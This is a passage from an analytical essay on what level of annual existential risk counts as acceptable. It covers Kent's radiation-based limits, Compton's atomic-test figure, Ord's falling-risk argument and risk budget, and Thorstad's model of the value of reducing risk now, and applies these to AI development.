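Regulators have set limits on much smaller disasters for decades. The UK's National Radiological Protection Board required that the risk of serious harm to health from a nuclear waste site stay below 1 in 100,000 a year. Operators had to keep looking for improvements until the risk was below 1 in a million. The limits applied to the people most at risk, typically a group of a few to a few hundred.

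An individual risk limit of one in a million per year does not carry straight over to extinction, because it does not distinguish between a million unconnected accidents and one event that kills everybody. An annual extinction risk of one in a million would meet that limit, since each person on Earth would have a one-in-a-million chance of dying that way each year.

Kent corrects for the number of deaths. He begins with a principle of risk analysis: the loss of N lives is at least N times as bad as the loss of one. A small chance of killing everybody is then at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number. With six billion people alive when he wrote, the physicists' bound of 2 in 100 million came to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would have authorised the collider had it been certain to kill 120 people. (The head of CERN's own panel thought it "absurd"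 to multiply the two numbers.)

He then applies the radiation rules, which cap the risk of killing about five people at one in a million a year. Dividing the expected deaths this allows by six billion people gives an annual limit of about 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million billion, on the risk of killing everyone.

This still leaves out future generations. Kent supposes that ten billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, each for a hundred years. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, about ten million times as many as he counted before, and lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year. He admits that including future generations is controversial, since it depends on how much weight their lives deserve, as does Parfit's comparison of two wars.

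Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, reached a similar figure by starting from duties instead of death tolls. He considered three duties: to treat future generations fairly, to let humanity finish its business, and to keep humanity's options open. All three led to an acceptable risk of extinction at or below 10⁻²⁰.

Kent partly accepts the objection that limits this strict are based only on the possible harm from a risk and leave out the benefits of taking it. A collider might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. The objection is stronger for AI. A system that added one in a billion to the annual risk, but helped prevent pandemics that posed a far greater risk, would far exceed Kent's limit while making humanity safer. A limit on total risk avoids this problem because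 it covers both the risk the system adds and the risk it removes.

To the complaint that his limits are utopian and would halt progress, Kent replies that regulators already use a limit of one in a million quite widely, and that nobody has shown how far careful work could reduce the risk from any specific mechanism. This is a fair answer for a collider, where theory already suggests that the true risk is zero, but 10⁻²² a year is hard to take seriously as a target for a civilisation with many competing AI developers.

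### Compton's figure

Before the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Buck published the interview in 1959.

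Kent could not find any calculation that would produce such a number. The Los Alamos analysis gave strong physical reasons why the atmosphere would not burn, but no probability. When Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had played a key part in the theoretical work, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". The Guardian misreports the figure as 1 in 3 million, which is a ninth of three in a million, and dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, repeats the error.

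The physics behind the figure is worthless, but Compton apparently did believe that three in a million was about the highest acceptable risk for getting the bomb in the middle of a world war. His limit is rare evidence of how much risk a person in charge was willing to accept.

The physicist Max Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant". PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes his definition, the probability that "we will lose control over" superintelligence. Tegmark's own figure for the danger from such AI is 90%. The Compton constant is an estimate to compare with a limit, not itself a criterion for when the danger is over, so a company could calculate it correctly, get 5%, and still continue its work.

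The table shows what the main candidates would mean if each were the total annual existential risk and stayed constant.

| Annual risk | Origin of the number | Survival over 1,000 years | Survival over 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Stern's discount rate | 37% | near zero |
| 1 in 14,000 | Near-certain bound on natural extinction | 93% | near zero |
| 1 in 87,000 | Natural bound from *Homo sapiens* | 98.9% | 0.001% |
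| 1 in 100,000 | Upper UK radiation limit | 99% | 0.005% |
| 3 in a million | Compton's limit, taken every year | 99.7% | 5% |
| 1 in 870,000 | Natural bound from the genus *Homo* | 99.9% | 32% |
| 1 in a million | Ord's natural risk; lower UK radiation limit | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | Russell's ceiling for AI | 99.999% | 99% |
| 1 in a billion | Asteroid test | 99.9999% | 99.9% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | Kent, from radiation limits | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

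Apart from Stern's figure, the proposed risk levels differ little in their effect over a thousand years, but they differ a great deal over a million. The natural levels are too high for a long reflection of the length MacAskill had in mind. Russell's ceiling is the highest level in the table that gives such a reflection a better than 90% chance of finishing.

### Per year, per system, per decision

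The table has to list Compton's figure as a yearly risk, although he was thinking of a single set of tests. Taken once, a three-in-a-million risk of extinction lowers humanity's chance of a long future by three in a million, but the same risk taken every year would very probably end humanity within a million years. Whether such a risk is acceptable therefore depends on how many more like it will follow, which nobody at Los Alamos could have known.

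Trammell and Aschenbrenner build this difference into their models. In one kind of model, the risk comes from the state of the world. As long as certain weapons exist, for instance, each year brings some chance that somebody uses them, so leaving that state sooner reduces the total risk. In the other kind, the risk comes from experiments. Each new technology adds some risk, so the total depends on how many experiments there are, and doing the same ones sooner doesn't change it.

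Advanced AI probably brings both kinds of risk. Training or releasing a new system is an experiment, and a world that runs on thousands of powerful systems is a state. Write s for the yearly risk from the state of the world, k for the number of new systems in a year, and q for the risk that each one adds. The annual risk is then approximately

h ≈ s + kq

Suppose that a regulator adopts Russell's figure, but as a limit on each new system instead of on AI as a whole. If developers release a hundred such systems a year and each only just passes, the annual risk from releases alone is one in a million. Over a million years that cuts the chance of survival from 99% to 37%. (The systems may share the same flaws, in which case adding their risks overstates the total. It never understates it.)

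Experiments cause a further difficulty for any criterion applied to one year at a time. In a year when nobody trains a new system, kq is zero and the annual risk may fall below the limit. The acute risk period would then count as over, even if the risk rose above the limit again when training resumed. The annual risk therefore has to stay below the limit over the whole horizon, including the risk from later experiments.

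A limit also has to specify which events it covers. Most of the numbers above cover only extinction, not other existential catastrophes such as a permanent tyranny. Lesser disasters are much more frequent. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts eleven events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. For events that killed at least 10%, the rate is about 0.2% a year. A government that promised to keep "catastrophic risk" below one in a million would have to say which kind of event it meant.

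### Why a safe record cannot confirm these levels

If humanity did reach one of these levels, a run of safe years would be weaker evidence of it than people might expect.

At an annual risk of p, the chance of n safe years falls to 5% when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So after n safe years one can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above

p ≈ 3 / n

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reason in the same way. Their one-in-ten bound replaces the 3 with 2.3, and their near-certain bound replaces it with 13.8.

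Humanity has survived the 81 years since the Trinity test. If the yearly risk was constant over that time, this record rules out only rates above 3.7%, and at that rate the chance of surviving another century would be about 2.5%. Confirming the natural level of 1 in 870,000 would take about 2.6 million years of survival, and confirming Russell's level would take 300 million. Confirming Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ would take more than 200,000 times the present age of the universe.

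A 90% chance of surviving T years requires an annual risk p below 0.105/T, and confirming that level takes 3/p years. Together, these formulas mean that the safe record must be about 28 times as long as the period one wants to be confident about. Anyone relying on experience alone would have to wait some 28,000 years before beginning a thousand-year stable period.

Even that assumes the risk stays constant. The AI systems of one decade may have little in common with those of the next, so the record of the earlier systems is weak evidence about the later ones.

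Collider physicists could draw on a much longer record, pointing out that cosmic rays have been producing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. But Kent notes that the comparison depends on assumptions about how strangelets would form and move, and that a very small bound can be trusted no more than those assumptions. The bounds were also set at a catastrophe rate that would have given the Moon a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against that rate. Advanced AI has no comparable record.

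The risk of extinction can't be extrapolated directly from the rate of smaller disasters. In the historical record, disasters that kill 10% of the population are a tenth as frequent as those that kill 1%. If the rate fell by the same factor again between 10% and 100%, the risk of extinction would be about 0.02% a year. But at that rate, *Homo sapiens* would have had less than a one in a hundred million billion chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the pattern must break somewhere between the plagues and wars that people have survived and extinction. Nobody knows where it breaks for new technologies.

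That leaves judgement, which varies widely. Clancy draws on a forecasting tournament of subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting near-term events. From their answers, he estimates that the experts put the annual extinction risk from new biological dangers about 140 times higher than the superforecasters did, even after long debate between the two groups. The risk could easily be below a fixed limit by the superforecasters' estimate and above it by the experts'.

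Tonn and Stiefel (2014), in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, allow for such disagreement by describing the risk with a lower and an upper probability. They ask what society should do when some estimation methods put the risk above the acceptable threshold. Kent's stricter rule for bounds is to assume that the true risk is as high as the bound allows and ask whether one would still go ahead. Under that rule, the superforecasters' low estimate would not justify declaring the danger over while the experts' high estimate remained credible.

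## Whether the risk must keep falling

In *The Precipice*, Ord wants humanity to bring this century's risk down to a very low level and then keep reducing it, century after century. Whether the risk must keep falling depends on how long the future can last and on the level the risk is approaching.

### Ord's argument

Ord's first premise is that any constant risk above zero eventually makes a catastrophe certain, because the chance of survival shrinks towards zero. At a risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, only 5% as long as it has already survived.

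His second premise is that nobody can reduce the risk to zero. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) gives a physical reason: every safeguard is finite, so some random event will always be too large for it.

Humanity can last for ever, then, only if the risk keeps falling. Ord says the risk can never reach zero, but it must be able to get as close to zero as one likes. If some hazard always added a risk of at least one in a million per century, whatever anyone did, humanity could not survive for ever. Ord is fairly hopeful that the risk can keep falling, because better institutions and a better understanding of the dangers reduce risk in later centuries too, so the same effort each century could keep lowering it. He also thinks humanity may run out of new dangerous technologies to invent.

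His numerical example starts from a risk of 1% this century, which people then cut by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. The chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.46%

The product levels off because the risks in it never add up to more than 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1, however many centuries pass. The total risk over the entire future is therefore about the same as the risk over ten centuries at 1% each.

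Cutting the risk by a tenth every century eventually becomes very demanding. In the 45th century the risk drops below one in 10,000, which is Ord's estimate of the natural risk per century. From then on, people have to stop endangering themselves and also protect themselves against asteroids, supervolcanoes and all other natural threats, and this protection has to improve every century.

### The risk budget

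Ord wants humanity to set "a strict risk budget over our entire future" and divide it carefully among the generations. In his example, the budget is 0.1, and people in each century use a tenth of what is left. They use 0.01 in the first century, 0.009 in the second, and about 65% of the budget over the first ten.

Unlike a budget of money, a risk budget can seem to refill, because people who have survived a risk no longer face it. Looking ahead from their own time, they may feel entitled to a fresh budget of 0.1 and use a tenth of it. If people in every century do this, the risk stays at 1% per century and catastrophe is eventually certain. The budget limits the total risk only if later generations accept that earlier ones have used part of it, which nothing in their own situation forces them to do.

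### The finite-sum condition

Assuming that no single year carries a risk of 100%, humanity has some chance of surviving for ever if and only if the yearly risks h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on add up to a finite sum.

Suppose first that the sum is infinite. Since 1 − h is never larger than e^(−h), the chance of surviving n years is at most

e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ))

and this goes to zero as the sum in the exponent grows without limit.

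If the sum is finite, there is some year N after which the remaining risks add up to less than a half. The chance of a catastrophe after year N is at most that sum, so a civilisation that reaches year N has a better than even chance of lasting for ever. The chance of reaching year N is above zero, because only finitely many years come before it.

Other fields use the same condition under other names. *Survival Strategies* (2008), Eubanks's paper on how anything from computer files to civilisations might last indefinitely, calls a sequence of yearly survival chances "survivable" if the chance of lasting for ever is above zero. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) explains that, in the statistics of lifespans, a finite cumulative hazard means some members of a population never fail. Statisticians call their share the "cure fraction".

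Existential security requires the sum of the yearly risks to be small as well as finite. If the risk starts at 10% a year and halves every fifty years, the sum is about 7, which leaves humanity less than one chance in a thousand of surviving.

### Paths that fall and still fail

The table compares several ways the risk per century could change. In the last row, the risk is zero except in the centuries listed.

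| Risk in each century | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 90% | near zero | near zero | 0 |
| 1%, falling by a tenth per century | 94% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The same, but never below 1 in 10,000 | 94% | 33% | near zero | 0 |
| 1%/n in century n | 97% | 91% | 85% | 0 |
| 1%/n^1.1 in century n | 97% | 94% | 92% | 90% |
| 1% in centuries 10, 100, 1,000 and so on | 99% | 96% | 93% | 0 |

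In the third row, the risk falls as in Ord's example until it reaches his estimate of the natural level, and then stays there. The early centuries are as safe as in his example, but the constant risk afterwards makes long-term survival very unlikely. Over a billion years, how fast the risk first fell makes almost no difference.

Backup copies run into the same problem. Eubanks imagines storing data on a hard drive that has an even chance of failing each year. The owner adds one drive every year and replaces any that fail, so the data disappear only if all the drives fail in the same year. The chance that they last for ever is

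(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 29%

But this assumes that the drives fail independently. If there is also a constant chance, however small, that something destroys all of them at once, the data will certainly be lost eventually. Sandberg and Armstrong reach the same conclusion, and expect such shared risks to be greater than the risk of all the copies failing separately. For humanity, then, the level below which the shared risks cannot fall matters most.

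### The 1%/n case

A risk of 1%/n in century n has no floor and falls in every century, yet it adds up without limit. After N centuries the sum is roughly

0.01 × (ln N + 0.58)

The logarithm grows forever, but extremely slowly. Over a billion years, or ten million centuries, the sum is about 0.167 and the chance of survival is 85%. The chance falls to a half only after about 7 × 10³¹ years.

Humanity has a 90% chance of surviving forever in Ord's example and no chance of doing so on this path, but it would be more likely to survive the first 1.2 million years on this path. Anyone who cares mainly about that period should therefore prefer this path.

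A small difference in how fast the risk falls can also separate success from failure. Sandberg and Armstrong show that if the risk falls in proportion to 1/t^α, the total risk over all time is finite when α is above 1 and infinite when α is exactly 1. In the table, raising the exponent from 1 to 1.1 raises the chance of lasting for ever from zero to 90%. Yet after a billion years the risk with an exponent of 1.1 is still a fifth of the risk with an exponent of 1, and both are so small that nobody could measure the difference.

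Their result for backup copies is just as sensitive to small changes. Suppose each settlement has an independent one-in-ten chance of dying out each century, and people rebuild any that are lost. If the number of settlements grows as the base-10 logarithm of time in centuries, reaching six after a million centuries, the risk of losing them all in a given century falls as 1/t, and the sum of these risks over all centuries is infinite. If the number grows as the base-5 logarithm, reaching eight or nine by then, the sum is finite.

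In ordinary mathematics, the total is infinite both on the 1%/n path and at a constant 1%, although the two are very different in practice. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) proposes a finer method that uses infinite numbers of different sizes. If adding 1 forever gives the infinite number ω, the area under the curve 1/x is only log ω, which is far smaller. By this method, the chance of lasting forever is infinitesimal on both paths, but vastly larger on the 1%/n path.

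### Rises and flat stretches

The risk does not have to fall every year. If it jumps to 2% for one century, humanity loses about 2% of its chance of long-term survival. If the risk then returns to its old path, its sum over all centuries stays finite.

Recurring rises are more dangerous. The last row of the table has a 1% risk in the 10th century, the 100th, the 1,000th and so on, with no risk in between. Each gap is ten times as long as the one before, so only seven dangerous centuries occur in a billion years. The risks still add up to infinity, because each rise adds the same amount and the rises never stop. If humanity keeps inventing new ways to destroy itself, surviving for ever requires later inventions to be less dangerous, not just rarer.

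Risk doesn't always have to keep falling, either, because a constant risk can be low enough if the future has to end at some point. Ord describes his 90% as the chance that humanity lasts until it meets some outside limit, perhaps the death of the last stars. With such a limit, the total risk before the end matters much more than whether the infinite sum converges.

In practice, the risk still has to fall a long way, because humanity could not expect a long future if the risk stayed at Ord's estimate of its present level. But it could stop falling once it is low enough for humanity to have a good chance of surviving the time that remains.

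### Level and speed together

Suppose the annual risk is h today and halves every H years. After t years it is h × 2^(−t/H), and the total over the whole future is the area under that curve:

h × H / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × h × H

A risk that starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years adds up to about 0.144 over all time, so humanity has roughly an 87% chance of surviving forever.

Eubanks expresses this as "years at risk", the number of years at the starting level of risk that would be as dangerous as the whole future. If each year's risk is b times the previous year's, that number is 1/(1 − b). When the risk halves every ten years, it is about 15.

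A budget for total risk therefore allows a higher starting level if the risk falls faster. The table gives the highest acceptable starting level for several halving times.

| Halving time | Highest starting risk per year, for a 90% chance of lasting for ever | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.5% | 0.14% |
| 10 years | 0.73% | 0.07% |
| 50 years | 0.15% | 0.014% |
| 100 years | 0.07% | 0.007% |
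| 1,000 years | 0.007% | 0.0007% |

If the present risk is 0.18% a year, as Ord's estimate implies, and starts to fall today, it has to keep halving about every 40 years for humanity to have a 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

The same annual risk can thus be acceptable or far too high, depending on how it changes in later years, which a measurement of this year's risk alone does not show. If the risk starts at 0.07% a year and halves every ten years, humanity has a 99% chance of lasting for ever. If it stays at 0.07%, the chance of surviving even a thousand years is about a half.

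Delay is expensive too. If the risk stays at h for D years before it starts to halve, the total is

h × (D + H / ln 2)

If the risk is 1% a year and halves every ten years once it starts to fall, a thirty-year delay before the fall begins raises the total risk, summed over all years, from 0.144 to 0.444 and lowers the chance of survival from 87% to 64%.

The formula also holds only if the risk can keep halving forever. If an annual risk of f never goes away, it adds f × T to the total over T years. A floor of one in ten million a year adds another 0.1 over a million years, however fast the rest of the risk falls.

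### Applying the test to AI

Models of AI development apply the same reasoning about falling risk to months rather than centuries. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk from each AI company, for example at 1% a month. Such a cap limits the monthly risk but does not make it fall. A constant hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means an 11% chance of catastrophe. If a single company stayed exactly at the cap for ten years, the chance would be 70%.

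In Gan's model, the risk falls because safety research builds up knowledge that makes all later systems less dangerous. Without that knowledge, the most advanced system in his scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times, and each halving takes 2.9 months even if all the company's computing power goes into safety research, so they need at least 17 months. Gan bases the scenario on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and he stresses that nobody has measured how much a month of research reduces the danger. The halving time matters as much as the level of danger, but it is therefore close to a guess.

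Similar figures show how much difference research makes during a pause in AI development. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a pause removes the danger of moving to stronger systems, but the existing systems remain dangerous. With the safety effort assumed there, a year of research multiplies the hazard by about 0.36, so it halves roughly every eight months. If the existing systems pose a risk of 1% a month when the pause begins, the total over an endless pause is about 0.12. Without any safety research, the total over the same pause would be infinite. (Researchers might also run out of things to learn from the paused systems, in which case the hazard would level off at a floor.)

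Once development resumes, the halving time has to compete with the growth of the danger. Suppose safety work halves the risk every H years, while more capable technology doubles it every D years. The risk then falls only if H is shorter than D, and its actual halving time is

H × D / (D − H)

If safety work alone would halve the risk every 10 years (H) and advancing technology alone would double it every 15 (D), the risk halves only every 30 years, and the total risk over time is three times as high as it would be if technology stood still. If technology doubles the risk faster than safety work halves it, the total has no limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster technological growth makes a finite total infinite, even though safety policy improves on the same schedule.

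Perhaps development cannot go on forever if the total risk has to stay finite. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) considers an AI that repeatedly modifies itself, with a gate that decides which changes to allow. The gate should let useful changes continue without limit, while the probabilities of letting a harmful change through must add up to a finite sum. Scrivens argues that a gate that sorts changes into safe and unsafe cannot do both if the two kinds overlap in the features it uses and its risk falls as a power of time. To become strict enough, it has to reject nearly all the useful changes. A gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe avoids this problem.

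The result concerns one kind of gate under particular assumptions, so applying it directly to a civilisation would be rash. But regulators who approve new technologies by judging how dangerous they look may face a similar choice, since they too would have to become ever stricter to keep the total finite.

### When only the estimate falls

So far this section has treated the risk as known. When people have to estimate it, their estimate can fall for years even if nothing has become safer.

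In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) uses a problem from Pierre-Simon Laplace to explain how this happens. An urn contains black and white balls in unknown proportions. Somebody draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. If every proportion was equally likely at the start and the first n balls were all white, the chance that the next one is black is 1/(n + 2). This estimate falls with every white ball drawn, even though the contents of the urn never change.

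If a catastrophe is the black ball, the 81 years since the first atomic test give an estimated risk of 1/83, or about 1.2%, for the next year. After another 81 safe years, the estimate would be 1/164, or about 0.6%. It would have halved even if nobody had dismantled a single weapon or made a single AI system safer. Ord describes this as an increase in the evidence for robustness without an increase in its causes.

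People's estimate of the risk can fall even while the true risk rises. Ord shows that this happens in the long run if the true risk grows as a fixed power of time and people are suitably unsure how large it was at the start. The only exception is when the risk grows exponentially or faster. A government could therefore calculate correctly and honestly report a falling risk while the world became more dangerous every year.

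The estimate cannot fall below the lowest rate considered possible at the outset. Suppose the annual risk is either 1% or 0.01%, with equal probability. The estimate then starts at about 0.5% and can never fall below 0.01%. It is 0.28% after 100 safe years and below 0.02% after 500, because a world with the higher risk would probably not have lasted so long.

*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* makes a related criticism of the astrophysicist Richard Gott's rule, which implies that something that has lasted T years has about a 1/T chance per year of ending. People usually know something about how long a thing tends to last before it fails, and this should limit how much its age reassures them. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few decades already has such a time scale, so a long history without advanced AI should barely reassure them.

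Laplace's estimate also falls roughly as 1/n, which is too slow to give humanity any chance of surviving for ever. After 81 safe years, his method gives a 7.6% chance of surviving another thousand. The method treats every constant rate as equally likely, so it assigns no probability to a rate of exactly zero, and any other constant rate eventually ends in catastrophe.

Expecting more than this requires some credence that the yearly risks have a finite sum. The chance of lasting forever is that credence multiplied by the chance of survival if the sum is finite. Suppose somebody gives 20% credence to a path like Ord's, with a 90% chance of survival, and 80% to a constant risk of 0.1% a year. Humanity's chance of lasting forever is then 18%, and 80 of the remaining 82 percentage points come from the possibility that the risk stays constant.

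A thousand years without a catastrophe would be evidence, raising the credence from 20% to just under 40%, because a constant annual risk of 0.1% would probably have caused one by then. But the result would still depend mostly on the starting credence.

In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) show how sensitive such answers can be. They treat the share of civilisations that survive their early dangers as unknown, and ask what we can learn about it from living in a young one. If long-lived civilisations were common, they would contain almost everybody who ever lives, so a person chosen at random would probably belong to one. Finding ourselves in a young civilisation is therefore evidence that few survive. If we start by treating every share as equally likely, and long-lived civilisations have a million times as many people as short-lived ones, our chance of long-term survival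 is about 7%.

The result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. In two of the cases Gerig and colleagues consider, the chance of survival is nearly the same before the update, but afterwards it is about 2% in one and four in a million in the other. The cases differ only in how quickly the probability of facing a given number of threats falls as that number grows. The argument also depends on treating ourselves as a random sample of the people who actually exist, and Gerig and colleagues disagree among themselves about an alternative assumption that would cancel the effect.

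### The objection that nobody can certify "for ever"

If existential security is a condition on all future time, no generation can confirm that humanity has met it, even with perfect knowledge of past and present risks. Whether an infinite sum is finite does not depend on any limited number of its terms. Two civilisations could face the same risks as each other for a billion years and still differ in whether their total risk is finite.

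A defender of Ord can reply that people don't have to observe the whole future to judge where they are heading. They can ask whether their institutions are set up to reduce the risk and will pass the task on. If people bring the risk down each century to at most nine tenths of the previous century's level, the total over all centuries can never exceed ten times the first century's risk. Each generation then has a finite task that it can try to check, and if every generation succeeds, the condition on the infinite future is met.

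This reply is good but limited. It also gives people a reason to ask why an estimate of the risk has fallen. If it fell because they replaced unsafe AI systems or secured dangerous laboratories, the cause of the decline may continue. If it fell only because another decade passed without disaster, they have learned something about the risk but done nothing to reduce it.

But the institutions that keep the risk falling can also fail. If they have a constant chance of collapsing permanently, after which the danger returns, humanity has no chance of lasting forever, because the constant risk now comes from the institutions instead of the weapons. For the institutions to have a 90% chance of lasting even a million years, their chance of collapse must be below about one in 95,000 per century. No human institution is old enough to provide evidence of such reliability.

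Sandberg and Armstrong's backup scheme has the same problem, because the system that detects and replaces lost copies can also fail. They suggest keeping several independent systems that can repair one another, with further systems to maintain those, and slowly adding more. Political institutions are harder to copy than computer files, and a single war or ideology may bring them all down at once.

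Being able to rebuild failed institutions greatly improves the chance of survival. Suppose the institutions lapse once in a thousand centuries, each lapse lasts a century, and the existential risk during that century is 1%. Lapses then add an average risk of one in 100,000 per century, or about 10% over a million years. That leaves roughly a 90% chance of survival, even though the institutions fail about ten times. If they could not be rebuilt, they would have less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting the million years.

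## How the end state affects the value of reducing risk now

Many people who hope for a long future think preventing an existential catastrophe this century is worth vastly more than anything else they could do. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this depends on how safe humanity will be afterwards. If the risk stays high, preventing one catastrophe mostly leaves people exposed to the next.

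### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts from a model of Ord's with three assumptions. Every century humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century carries the same existential risk, r. Every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

Humanity gets the value of this century with probability 1 − r, the value of the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the whole future is

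v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century this comes to only 4v, or four centuries' worth of human life. At 0.1% it is 999v.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in any later century. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after, which adds up to v/r. The cut is therefore worth

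fr × v/r = fv

The value of a given fractional cut in this century's risk doesn't depend on r. When r is high, the cut prevents more catastrophes, but the expected future saved by preventing each one is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether that risk is 20% or 2%, and eliminating it is worth only v.

Reducing risk looks even less valuable when risk is high if we compare equal reductions in percentage points instead of these two halvings. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.01v/r, which is 0.5v when the risk is 2% and 0.05v when it is 20%. This comparison may seem fairer, since taking ten percentage points off a risk is probably harder than taking off one.

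Reducing the risk for longer helps less than one might hope. Removing all risk for N centuries is worth Nv if it then returns to its old level. By the same reasoning, a thirty-year respite from every existential risk is worth thirty years of human life if people do nothing with it that makes later years safer. Thorstad also considers an action that cuts the risk by a fraction f in every century for ever, which is worth

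f/(1 − f) × v/r

If existential risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by 10% is worth about 0.56v. Permanently cutting it by 90% is worth only 45v, because humanity would still not last long at the remaining risk of 2% per century.

### A danger that ends

Thorstad then adds the time of perils. The risk is r for N centuries, and afterwards it falls to a lower level, s, and stays there. By the same sum as before, reaching the safe period is worth

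S = v(1 − s)/s

If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, the chance of surviving the century again rises by fr. Humanity still has to get through the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, which it does with probability (1 − r)^(N−1). The cut is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × S

The part before the plus sign is the value gained during the dangerous centuries, and it cannot exceed fv. Any value beyond fv has to come from the part containing S, the value of the end state.

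Take a 10% cut when the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards. The gain during the dangerous period is 0.036v. The chance of reaching safety rises by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016, and safety is worth 999v, so the total is about 16v. (The running text of Thorstad's penultimate draft gives 160 centuries for this case, but the formula and the draft's own table give 16.)

The table shows Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in risk when the present risk is 20% per century. It also gives the later risk as a yearly figure.

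| Later risk per century | Later risk per year | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 1 in a million | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

The present risk of 20% per century converts to about 0.22% a year.

Thorstad illustrates the effect of N with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long, happy life follows, the person should go to great lengths to survive. If it lasts a year, the chance of surviving is below one in 10³⁵, and the person would do better to enjoy the time left.

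Whether a high present risk makes acting more important therefore depends on how long the risk lasts. If the danger lasts two centuries, the part of the value of reducing risk now that comes from the end state is about eight times as large at a risk of 20% per century as at 2%. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, that part is about 2,000 times smaller at 20% than at 2%.

### What a lower residual risk is worth

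When the residual risk s is small, the value of the end state, S, is approximately v/s, so cutting s to a tenth makes the end state about ten times as valuable. If the dangerous period is short, reducing today's risk also becomes about ten times as valuable. Saying only that the risk will become "low" doesn't distinguish between the top and bottom rows of Thorstad's table, which differ by a factor of a hundred.

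Thorstad's lowest level, one in a million a year, is Ord's estimate of the natural risk. Several of the proposed fixed levels are much lower. The next table applies Thorstad's formula to them, again assuming a present risk of 20% per century and a 10% cut in that risk.

| Later risk per year | Origin | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Stern's discount rate | 0.19v | 0.11v | 0.1v |
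| 1 in a million | Ord's natural risk | 160v | 27v | 0.1v |
| 1 in 100 million | Russell's ceiling for AI | 16,000v | 2,700v | 0.5v |
| 1 in a billion | Asteroid test | 160,000v | 27,000v | 3.7v |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | Kent, from radiation limits | 160 billion v | 27 billion v | 3.6 million v |

If the risk only falls to Stern's level, the cut is worth hardly more than 0.1v, its value if the risk never fell.

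The last column qualifies Thorstad's point about long periods of danger. His values for N = 50 are all about 0.1v because his table stops at the natural level of risk. If the residual risk is below about one in 28 million a year, most of the value comes from the end state again, even though humanity has only about one chance in 70,000 of surviving the fifty dangerous centuries. Ten additional dangerous centuries roughly cancel out a tenfold cut in the residual risk.

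The values in the bottom row depend on humanity's future having no external time limit. If it has to end in a billion years, S cannot exceed ten million v. Cutting the residual risk from one in a billion a year to one in ten billion then raises S by only about half, and further cuts add almost nothing. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, reaching Kent's limit makes a 10% cut in today's risk worth 160,000v instead of 160 billion v.

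Discounting future lives sets a much tighter limit. If welfare counts for 0.1% less each year, the whole future after the dangerous period is worth less than ten centuries of undiscounted welfare, however safe it is. Anyone who discounts like this has little reason to care whether the residual risk is one in a million or one in a billion.

Without a discount, the model implies that improving the end state can be worth far more than making it likelier that humanity gets there. With two dangerous centuries at 20% and a residual risk of 0.1% per century, the future is worth about 641v. Removing all the risk from the two dangerous centuries would raise this to 1,001v. Leaving those centuries as they are and cutting the residual risk to 0.01% would raise it to about 6,400v. (Whether anyone alive today can do that is another matter.)

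### If later centuries are worth more

Thorstad's model assumes that every century has the same value, which is hard to believe. Later centuries may have more people, living longer and better lives, and critics say the model therefore undervalues survival.

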